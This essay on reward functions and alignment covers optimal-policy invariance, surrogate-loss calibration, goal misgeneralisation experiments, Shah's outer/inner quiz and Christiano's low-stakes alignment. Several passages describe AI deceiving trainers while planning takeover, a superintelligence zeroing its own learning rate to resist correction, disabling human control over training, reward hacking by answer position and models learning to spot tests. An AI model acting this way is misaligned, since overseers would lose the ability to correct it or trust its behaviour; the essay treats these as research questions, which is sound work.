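A reward can look quite unlike the designers' goal and still have exactly the right optimal policies, which is a good reason to use the optimum reading rather than require the two to be equal up to constants. But rewards that are equivalent at the optimum can differ in training. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential has the same effect on a learner's updates as changing its initial Q-values, which are its estimates of what each action is worth. Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that how much a potential speeds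 up learning depends on those initial values and on the original rewards. They show that adding a constant to the potential can make it more effective without changing the preferences the reward encodes.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out every change to a reward that preserves the set of optimal policies in a given environment. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is some function Ψ, which assigns a value to each state, such that

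$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. The best actions must deliver the full value Ψ(s), and all other actions must fall short. How far each of them falls short is left completely open.

This freedom matters because trained agents are rarely optimal. Suppose the designers' goal gives 1 for the right answer, 0.9 for a slightly worse one and −100 for a disaster, but their reward function mistakenly swaps the last two values. The right answer is still the only optimum, so the reward is aligned on the optimum reading. If training produces an agent that gives the right answer nine times in ten and causes a disaster the rest of the time, its average reward is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, but its average score under the designers' goal is −9.1. Skalse and colleagues note that, for algorithms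 that may miss the optimum, it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. Potential-based shaping preserves that ranking.

Their theorem also supports Kosoy's complaint. Even if someone could observe an agent's optimal behaviour in every state, many rewards would fit it equally well, so perfect inverse reinforcement learning wouldn't recover a unique objective. This is harmless in the environment where the observer watched the agent, because the same actions are optimal there under all these rewards.

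In a different environment they may not. Suppose that a robot learns to walk across a floor where it never slips, and that each safe step earns 1. No data from this floor constrains r, the reward for a step that ends in a fall. On a floor where the robot falls one time in ten, the expected reward for a step is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1\,r$$

A step is worth 0 if r is −9 and 100 if r is 991. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for the states and actions where the new environment behaves differently from the old one. For any expected rewards we choose there, some reward function produces exactly those values while giving the same expected rewards as the true one throughout the old environment. Even infinite data from the old environment can't rule out this function if the data depends only on how much each action is worth there. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on where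 an action leads, and it shows only that a bad reward function exists. A learning algorithm might still tend to learn a sensible one, but this would be due to its inductive bias.

### Where the optimum reading works

In classification, people can prove that minimising a loss gives them what they want. A program must label each input +1 or −1, and the goal is to make as few mistakes as possible. Directly minimising the number of mistakes usually takes too much computation, so engineers minimise a smoother surrogate loss. The program outputs a number f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The surrogate loss is φ(y f(x)), where y is the correct label and φ typically falls as the output becomes more confidently correct.

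Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, identify the weakest condition under which minimising a surrogate loss is a safe way to minimise classification error. The condition, called classification calibration, is that for every input where one label is more likely than the other, forcing the output to have the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest achievable loss.

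Take the exponential loss, φ(α) = e^(−α), and an input whose correct label is +1 with probability 0.8. The expected loss for an output α is

$$0.8\,e^{-\alpha} + 0.2\,e^{\alpha}$$

The minimum loss is 0.8, at α ≈ 0.69, which has the right sign. If the output is zero or negative, the lowest possible loss is 1. The exponential loss passes this test for every probability other than one half, so it is calibrated.

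Bartlett and colleagues also prove something about models that only come close to the minimum. With R for a model's error rate, R* for the lowest possible error rate, and R_φ and R*_φ for the corresponding averages of the surrogate, they show that

$$\psi(R - R^*) \le R_\varphi - R_\varphi^*$$

where ψ is a function that depends on the surrogate. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). A model whose average surrogate loss is within 0.02 of the minimum therefore makes mistakes at most 20 percentage points more often than the best possible classifier. If it is within 0.0002, the figure is 2 percentage points. Nothing in the bare definition of alignment at optimum gives a guarantee of this kind, and the disaster example shows how badly a near-optimal model can do without one.

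The proof is possible because the intended goal is a formula. The designers want a low error rate on D, and they train on data from D. Bartlett and colleagues also allow f to be any measurable function, which in practice means any function. Real models can choose only from a restricted class of functions, and Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, discuss earlier findings that calibration can be of limited value in that case.

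A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are x = 1 with label +1, the other 10 per cent are x = 10 with label −1, and the only available models are f(x) = wx. Any positive w gives an error rate of 10 per cent. The average exponential loss is

$$0.9\,e^{-w} + 0.1\,e^{10w}$$

and its minimum is at w ≈ −0.01. The classifier that minimises the loss therefore labels everything −1 and is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The same loss with unrestricted models would have led to no errors at all.

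### Low error and high regret

Bartlett's bound has no simple counterpart for a learned reward, even when the reward model is almost always right. Gao and colleagues found that optimising a learned reward exploits its errors. The worst errors may be on answers that are rare in the data.

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best answer to some prompt has a true reward of 0.9. A worthless answer to the same prompt appears in one of every thousand training examples, and the reward model scores it 1 instead of 0. It scores everything else correctly, so its average error is only 0.001. But a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the worthless answer every time. Its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is 0.9, the highest possible here.

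A small enough average error would have prevented the reward model from ranking the worthless answer above the best one. To make that mistake, its errors on the two answers must add up to at least 0.9. If each answer makes up at least a thousandth of the data, an average error below 0.0009 therefore rules this out. But if the worthless answer appears only once in a million examples, the average error must be below 0.0000009 to rule it out.

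Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a low enough expected error in a reward model guarantees low regret. They also prove that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when engineers penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, as is common when training language models on human feedback.

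## Does correct feedback in training settle behaviour in new situations?

A reward changes a model only if the training algorithm uses it. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an agent takes actions a₁ to a_N in situations s₁ to s_N and receives rewards r₁ to r_N. The algorithm then changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where π_w(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The sum contains only rewards that the agent actually received. Suppose two reward functions agree about everything an agent does in training and disagree about everything else. Two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same random numbers will then produce identical agents.

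This is the main argument for the feedback reading, which counts only the scores given in training. On this reading, the screen trick in the coin maze doesn't count against the button, because no agent put up a screen during training, so no mistaken press affected the weights.

### Byrnes's defence

Byrnes defends this way of judging a reward when the reward depends only on a system's outward behaviour. Suppose programmers want a system that tries to do X and get one that tries to do something else. Byrnes sees two ways this could have happened. The system may have been rewarded for doing the wrong thing (or punished for doing the right thing), or it may have done the right thing for the wrong reasons, which the reward function couldn't detect. If mistakes of the first kind are rare or absent, he thinks the reward function represents the programmers' intention as well as a reward of this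 kind can. Replacing it with one that sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour would seem only to make things worse.

Byrnes claims that if a system goes wrong despite being scored correctly, the programmers should change something other than the scores, such as the training environment. He doesn't claim that correct scores produce the right motivation. He thinks any plan that scores only outward behaviour, without looking at the system's internal state, is almost certainly terrible.

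A reader objected that there is no single reward for a system to "internalise" outside the training distribution. Byrnes agreed, and calls this problem ambiguity in the reward signal. For example, two versions of "be helpful" might be indistinguishable in training but differ greatly on whether brainwashing people is acceptable.

### Shah's quiz

Shah put two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, programmers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. They merge the useful ones and reward the system for them, and they judge usefulness correctly throughout training. Once deployed, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The second scenario is the same except that the system had noticed it was in training, and it wrote useful pull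 requests to trick the programmers while already planning to take over the world.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. These answers are hard to reconcile, because the second scenario is the first with more information. Let p be the probability that a system which behaves as in the first scenario was deceiving its trainers. Anyone who is certain that the second scenario is inner misalignment can be at most 1 − p confident that the first is outer misalignment, so to be 99 per cent confident, they would have to put the chance of deception at 1 per cent or less.

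One reader said he had reasoned roughly like this, though with less confidence. Shah doubts that many of the people he asked reasoned this way, because he expects most of them would find deception fairly likely once they had heard about the farms. He suspects that people say "outer" when a story is about the training process and "inner" when it is about how the trained model works. But most failures involve both a training process that produces a bad model and a bad model that does harm. People may instead reserve "inner" for deliberate deception. The quiz was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is better evidence about first reactions than about considered views.

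### Three ways to classify a failure

Shah considers three ways to classify failures more carefully. The first compares the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, the design objective, which they use to build the system, and the revealed objective, which best describes how the system behaves. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

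The programmers' design objective could be "how well the pull request implements the feature, as a programmer judges it" or "the chance that a programmer merges it". These agree throughout training but differ on the farms. Nobody ever gave a reward there, so how we classify the failure depends on what reward we imagine. Another reader pointed out that designers can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward code or asking the people who gave the labels. But he thought it made no sense to classify a failure by a reward that had no influence on the model. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be sceptical.

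Classifying failures by how the system generalised avoids having to imagine what rewards it would have received in new situations. A failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalised badly. Designers still have to consider actions that the system could have taken in the training situations but didn't. For example, they might ask whether the programmers would have rewarded a pull request that left out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. They also have to decide what makes feedback good, and how the quiz is classified depends on their answer.

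| How to classify the failure | Without the detail about deception | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| By objective, if the design objective is usefulness | Inner | Inner |
| By objective, if it is the chance of a merge | Outer | Outer |
| By generalisation, if good feedback rewards good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| By generalisation, if it rewards only good outputs chosen for good reasons | Unclear | Outer |

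In the last row, the programmers gave bad feedback every time they rewarded a useful pull request that the system wrote to deceive them. They could have avoided this only with some access to the system's internal cognition. The verdict in the third row is Byrnes's. In both scenarios, the system is never rewarded during training for behaviour that the programmers didn't want.

The third way is to classify a failure by its root cause. This helps when the feedback was slightly wrong and the generalisation was also poor, since the rule based on generalisation sets no threshold for how many wrong scores make a failure outer. Shah likes the idea but finds it hard to make precise, because many failures have no single root cause.

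He concludes that people should stop using the distinction to sort failures and use it to plan instead. Designers would choose a definition of good feedback and build a process that provides it. They would then search separately for new situations where the system would act badly despite that feedback, and fix its behaviour there.

### Ngo's definitions

Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives a series of definitions, which it calls framings. Framing 1 concerns a trained policy that is placed in a new environment without further training and does something competent but undesirable. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give it a low one. This definition is workable for, say, a Go program that trained against an AI and now plays a human. In a very different environment, there may be several reasonable ways to extend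 the reward function, which raises the question about the farms again.

Framing 1.5 classifies failures by their cause. Ngo suggests making it more precise by asking how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few rewards would have prevented it, the failure is clearly outer. If the inductive bias towards the misbehaviour is so strong that changing the rewards would hardly help, the failure is clearly inner.

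Framing 2 concerns what the policy is trying to achieve. Ngo defines a goal as an internal representation of a feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the policy's estimates of how good those outcomes are. If the correlation remains after controlling for other features, the goal is final, meaning the policy values it for its own sake. A policy is misaligned if its final goals are poorly correlated with human preferences, and a policy without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Misalignment is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards would have prevented the bad goals.

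Ngo admits this is less precise than Framing 1, but he thinks it is more useful for future systems that pursue goals. To apply it, researchers have to find the representations. He mentions an agent that plays the video game Quake III and has a neuron that becomes active when someone takes the agent's flag, though nobody knows exactly how such representations influence what the agent does.

### The agent that ran past the coin

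Experiments on goal misgeneralisation began with simple video games. Their rewards are short pieces of code, so researchers know what the reward would be in a new level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 and is the only reward. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

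The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Every reward in training had been correct. By Ngo's test this is a clear inner failure, because getting the coin and getting to the end always happened together on the original levels, so no change to the rewards there could have separated the two goals.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often it would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents got the coin slightly more often than that. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that its standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have gained the extra 3.63 points by learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so its score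 need not reflect a partial interest in coins. When the standard agent missed the coin, it carried on to the right.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what had replaced the coin as the goal. Their agents had a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a situation, and an actor, which chooses the actions. The critic gave its highest values to situations near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right from the same correct rewards, and neither had learned to value the coin.

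In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner, like the policy in the bottom row of the earlier table of maze policies. In another version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place, and in the test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The rewards did not favour colour over shape, so this preference must come from the inductive bias.

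An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even if the proxy doesn't perfectly match the goal in training. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

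### Breaking down or pursuing the wrong goal

These failures are different from those of an agent that breaks down in a new environment. To define the difference, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that it came from an agent pursuing some goal, and the other is that it came from a "device", which follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. They average over many possible goals and many possible rules:

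$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

η is the prior probability of each goal R or device d. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward in the new environment is low and p_agt is on average greater than p_dev. In a 20-by-20 grid, a policy that always walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, and it is hard to decide which goals to include.

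The distinction matters because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than a broken one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a three-dimensional game where the agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and did far worse than a random policy would have. The agent's inputs included its falling score, but this didn't help, because no training algorithm was using the score to change the weights.

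In a third example from Shah and colleagues, the agent's own success creates the new situation. The agent moves around a grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gets a reward of +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster, but if it has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. A good agent collects shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one group of agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

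Every agent had earned reward for apples and none had earned any for picking up a shield, so training contained the information needed to work out the right goal. But an agent with a general preference for shields also did well over 25 steps, so training did little to remove that preference. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

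Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often it does.

### Language models

In the same paper, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown values, and the computer asked the user for them before answering. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were consistent with a rule of always asking at least one question.

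Outside such toy tasks, it can be hard to tell whether the feedback was correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery shop. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative and then applied this to a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One InstructGPT author guessed that the labellers disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, and on the feedback reading, settling it would require knowing what the labellers did.

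*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart of CoinRun in which the training labels are clearly correct. The correct answer in its biased training questions is always option A, so a model can get the reward by choosing that position without regard to the content. The trained models learn to choose by position, and their behaviour also changes on data they never trained on. The paper measures how often a model's written reasoning supports the correct answer while the model selects the letter that was rewarded in training. As with CoinRun, the researchers deliberately built the confusion into the data, but the result shows that a model can read and reason about a question and still learn the cruder rule of choosing by position.

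In a stranger case, the training data had no obvious shortcut in it. Owain Evans, whose team studies how language models generalise, discussed it with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026. A model was trained on Adolf Hitler's innocuous personal preferences, such as his favourite soup or composer, and began to identify as Hitler. The data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. Someone who checked the answers one by one would have found nothing to correct, because the problem was that together they all matched Hitler's.

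Training material that isn't about the model's own tasks can also affect its behaviour. Language models are trained on many texts about AI systems that escape human control. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, and that documents about aligned AI might have the opposite effect. A model that predicts such documents accurately should get a low loss, so the scores are correct on the feedback reading. Training on the documents can still change how the model behaves in situations the scores didn't cover.

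### Broadening the training data

If correct feedback leaves several goals open, designers can add training situations in which those goals lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, surprisingly small changes to the training levels helped. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, and the agents became much better at pursuing it in the test. Randomising the coin in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues moved the coin only within the last 20 per cent of each level, and the agents then found coins anywhere in a level.

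The mouse's behaviour was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues placed its cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and enlarged the region in successive experiments. Performance improved, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So there is no general rule for how many new examples are enough, even among small games with similar agents.

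Both teams knew which proxy they were trying to rule out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks at a method that finds useful training situations automatically. Let V*(e) be the best score that any policy could get in environment e, and V^π(e) the score of the current policy π. The method aims for

$$\min_\pi \max_e\,[V^*(e) - V^\pi(e)]$$

so training concentrates on environments where the policy loses most compared with the best possible policy. In the earlier example with ten cells, the policy that always goes to the top-right cell loses nothing in the old mazes and 0.9 on average in the new ones. The method would therefore pick the new mazes.

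The paper finds that this helps to reduce goal misgeneralisation. It also shows why training on the environments with the lowest scores can fail. If a coin is walled in and unreachable, every policy scores 0 in that maze. An algorithm that selects for low scores would keep choosing the maze and teach the agent nothing. The regret there is also 0, so a method that selects for high regret would choose other environments. But the regret-based method can choose only from environments that the designers know how to generate and score.

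This is a serious limit for systems in wide use. Shah and colleagues point out that some features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and nobody thinks to vary them. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic on someone who always met her friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants instead of learning to arrange meetings where she prefers them. Designers could keep several models that all fit the training data and have the system ask a person whenever any of them disagree, but it may then ask too often to be useful.

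Seth Herd, in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), argues that being out of distribution is a matter of degree. Suppose a network learns to recognise forks from examples with three and five tines. A fork with four tines lies between the examples. One with six falls outside their range, but only in its number of tines. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from the examples. Herd thinks that going from training as a chatbot to running the world is a jump of the last kind. He would add to the training set more decisions of the sort that people worry about, such as whether the model should help copy its own weights out of the developer's control when a user argues convincingly that this would prevent a disaster.

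Herd expects this to help but not to be enough, and he worries that it could backfire. If developers trained a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason very well, then added some training in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power, its strong reasoning might later lead it to decide that this conclusion was a mistake. One reader believed that Anthropic had tried something similar with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had made it better at noticing when it was being tested. If so, the added scenarios may have taught the model how to behave in scenarios that look like tests. Herd's essay is an argument, and he says that little work has directly tested the idea on alignment.

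### When feedback never stops

In the cases so far, feedback stops before the new situation begins. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* considers what happens if it continues. He calls a setting low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only about the system's average behaviour over a long time. When the situation changes, the system may behave badly for a while, but its designers keep collecting data and retraining it, so it adapts before anything irreversible happens. They don't have to anticipate new situations, because each one becomes part of the training data.

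In Christiano's formal version, a system produces outputs y₁ to y_T. Let U_t(y) be the utility we would expect if the system produced output y at time t and were aligned from then on. Byrnes has pointed out that single actions are difficult to score. If a system starts a sentence with "The", nobody can tell whether that was a good word without knowing what will follow. Christiano's definition deals with this difficulty because it is based on the assumption that what follows is good.

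Write y*_t for the output of an aligned model at time t. Since U_t already assumes aligned behaviour afterwards, U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) equals U_t(y_t). The total loss compared with an aligned model is therefore a sum of losses from single decisions:

$$U_0(y^*_0) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\,[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)]$$

Now let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before the designers can train it on the results. The aim is to keep the total loss within a constant multiple of

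$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

Gradient descent is known to achieve this for convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold if the aligned model is easy enough to find. He also concedes that nobody can compute U_t exactly, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear.

The average loss per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, this expression equals 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. Under these conditions the feedback reading is nearly all we need, provided the feedback stays correct, which is a demanding requirement. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin it gradually if people didn't understand the steps well enough to score them.

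The bound becomes useless when a single decision can do great damage. If ρ is a million and k is still 100, getting the average down to 0.01 would take 10²⁰ decisions. A low average also doesn't help if the disaster comes early and ends the sequence.

Shah and colleagues ran an experiment that shows both outcomes. An agent lives in a grid with up to ten trees, gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down, and never stops learning. New trees appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 0.22 with five trees left, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave trees alone when they were scarce, and the grids recovered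 to between six and nine trees.

When Shah and colleagues set the chance of a new tree appearing in an empty grid to zero, the agent again cut down all the trees, and the grids never recovered. The reward function and the learning algorithm were unchanged. The experiment doesn't exactly match Christiano's setting, because the agent earned 1 for cutting down the last tree, whereas Christiano would score that action by its long-term effects. But even an accurate score would have come only after the agent had cut the tree down.

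Continued feedback must also be able to change the system's goals. Ngo thinks very capable systems might learn quickly from a few corrections, or might respond to a penalty by updating their beliefs but not their goals, learning only that people tend to catch this kind of misbehaviour. He leaves open whether goals would take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 gradient steps to change. The number matters only relative to how many steps the system needs to do something irreversible, such as disabling human control over its training.

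## Can a loss be judged by the thinking it produces?

Two agents can earn identical rewards throughout training and still behave differently in a new maze. On the production reading, we judge a loss by the cognition that training with it produces, so whether the reward was aligned depends on which agent training produced.

Turner thinks about losses in this way, although he would rather drop the word "aligned". In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he compares a loss function to a chisel. The loss shapes circuits, the groups of weights in a network that together carry out some computation, and it doesn't have to resemble the goal any more than a chisel has to resemble the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats describe the goal badly, because the trainer doesn't want a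 dog that only lifts its paws, but they are well chosen if the dog ends up standing on command.

### What a reward does to the weights

In the policy-gradient method described earlier, each action changes the weights by the step size η times the reward r times a gradient. The gradient has one entry for each weight and gives the direction of change that would make the action more probable. It depends on the situation, the action and the current weights, but not on the reward. Doubling r doubles every entry in the weight change, and switching the sign of r switches the sign of every entry, but r cannot change the ratio between two entries. Many practical algorithms first subtract an estimate of the expected reward from r, but the result is still a single number for each action.

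Suppose a very simple agent decides whether to head for a certain cell in a maze. It has two features, x₁ for gold in the cell and x₂ for the cell being in the corner, and it heads there with probability

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The number z is called the logit. In every training maze the gold coin is in the corner, and this network happens to represent gold by x₁ = 1 and the corner by x₂ = 3. Each feature is 0 when the thing is absent. If the agent heads for the cell, the update is

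$$(\Delta w_1, \Delta w_2) = \eta\, r\,(1-\pi)\,(x_1, x_2)$$

With both weights at zero, π is 0.5. If η is 0.1 and the reward is 1, the first successful trip adds 0.05 to w₁ and 0.15 to w₂. Every later update keeps the same ratio, because the two features always occur together. When w₁ reaches c, w₂ is 3c and the logit is c × 1 + 3c × 3 = 10c, with 90 per cent of it coming from the corner. When the gold coin is somewhere else, only the other 10 per cent of the logit remains.

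The table shows how likely this agent and two others are to head for a cell if training stops at a logit of 5. One of the others starts with weights of 3 for gold and −1 for the corner, which cancel out in the training mazes. The other starts from zero, but its network represents gold by 3 and the corner by 1.

| Cell | Zero starting weights | Starting weights 3 and −1 | Feature sizes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
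| Gold in the corner (training) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gold elsewhere | 62% | 97% | 99% |
| Corner without gold | 99% | 82% | 62% |

Given the same random numbers, all three agents take the same actions in training and receive the same rewards at every step. But the agent in the first column has hardly learned to seek gold, since it would head for an empty cell half the time anyway. The differences in how the agents generalise therefore come from their networks' representations and starting weights.

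Turner says that rewarding an agent for putting away rubbish reinforces the computations that produced the action, which is a useful but not quite exact summary of the formula. The gradient changes a weight according to how much it could have affected the action's probability, whether or not it did. At the first step of the example, both weights were zero, so neither feature influenced the agent's choice, yet the update strengthened both, and the corner feature more.

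Designers still have some control over the ratio, because they choose the situations in which the agent receives rewards. If the agent heads for a corner without gold and receives a reward of −1, only w₂ falls, since x₁ is 0. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels presumably helped for a similar reason.

People often say that training optimises a network to get a lot of reward, which is simpler than describing the updates training makes. According to Turner, Shah likes to call the simpler description the Newtonian mechanics of deep learning, and the description in terms of updates its quantum mechanics. The update description is more accurate but harder to reason with. Turner accepts the simpler one as a shortcut, but objects when people forget that it is a shortcut and treat the update description as an unusual theory of his own.

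### Feedback that is correct but unhelpful

The production and feedback readings can conflict, as in one of Turner's hypothetical examples, where an AI system already cares about people. Its developers search for situations in which it would leave its laboratory without permission, and they find one where it believes somebody outside is dying and there is no time to ask. The system leaves, and they penalise it. If the rule was always to ask first, the feedback was correct. But the update also weakens whatever made the system try to help a dying person, and this could make it less aligned than before. Turner concludes that demanding extreme robustness may have subtle drawbacks, but not that developers should avoid this kind of training.

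He also suggests that feedback matters most in early and middle training. A superintelligent system could secretly set its own learning rate to zero if it didn't want to change, or set the loss itself if it did. So the score its designers gave to its plan for a high-tech factory probably wouldn't matter.

One reader thought this still left a lot to score correctly. A system training in the real world keeps meeting new inputs. The people rewarding it for finding diamonds might accidentally show it cubic zirconia, or a program might freeze and give no rewards for a few minutes. Each mistake would shift the system's values a little. Turner answered that what matters is the reward given in situations that actually occur. The update formula supports his answer but also the reader's concern, because these mistakes do occur in training.

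Turner uses the same reasoning to defend taking seriously a very crude scheme, rewarding an AI whenever it makes its developer smile. Smiles would be a terrible thing for a powerful system to maximise, but if rewards merely shape circuits, the scheme is doomed only if every probable sequence of updates fails to build values that include caring about people. Turner doesn't think anyone knows whether that is so. He accepts that a plan isn't safe just because no one can say how it would fail. But he objects that researchers debate far more complicated feedback schemes when they can't yet predict the result of this one.

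### Training stories

Hubinger calls his format for stating such predictions a training story. Its training goal describes the model that designers hope to get, and must cover how the model works as well as what it does. Its training rationale explains why training will produce that model and not something else. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories (for SERI MATS)* (2022) uses the format to describe other people's proposals for safe advanced AI.

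For the coin maze, the training goal might be an agent that recognises gold coins and plans a route to the nearest one, without favouring any part of the maze. The rationale would then include the fact that the person presses the button only for gold, but the designers would also have to explain why the network would rely on gold more than on corners, or say which mazes they would add to make it do so.

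Hubinger has restated outer and inner alignment in these terms. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a loss function for which "a model that optimises this loss" would be a desirable training goal. Inner alignment is the problem of constructing a rationale that leads to such a model. Both problems belong to the same plan, which is to find an aligned loss and then aim for a model that optimises it. Turner quotes Hubinger's admission that presuming this was the right way to build an aligned model was "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology". The dog trainer has a good training story that doesn't fit this plan, because a dog that optimised for the early treats would just lift its paws.

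Hubinger later gave Turner another definition in private, under which the training goal is a model with the same goal that the loss describes. If the reward is for gold coins, the designers want an agent that cares about gold coins for their own sake. Turner wrote out their exchange as a dialogue, which Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account of his views. In it, Turner asks whether it would then matter that a fake display could fool the person with the button. Hubinger replies that it technically wouldn't matter if training produced the gold-seeking agent, but that in practice designers would need more reward data to rule out silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

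Turner objects much less to this definition, and his remaining worry is practical. If the reward has to look like a description of the goal, designers can't choose it for its effect on the network. They have to get the right agent by adjusting the inductive bias instead.

### Rewards that work better than the designer's goal

Some older reinforcement learning experiments show that an agent can do better by its designer's standard when its reward differs from that standard. The usual view in the field equates the reward with the task. *The Reward Problem* (2024) quotes the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, which defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximise a numerical reward signal".

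Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the two. They start from a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life. If an agent learns in environment E using reward function r, it has a history h(r, E), and the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

$$r^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\,[F(h(r,E))]$$

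This definition doesn't require r* to resemble F. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of a 2011 dissertation by Sorg.

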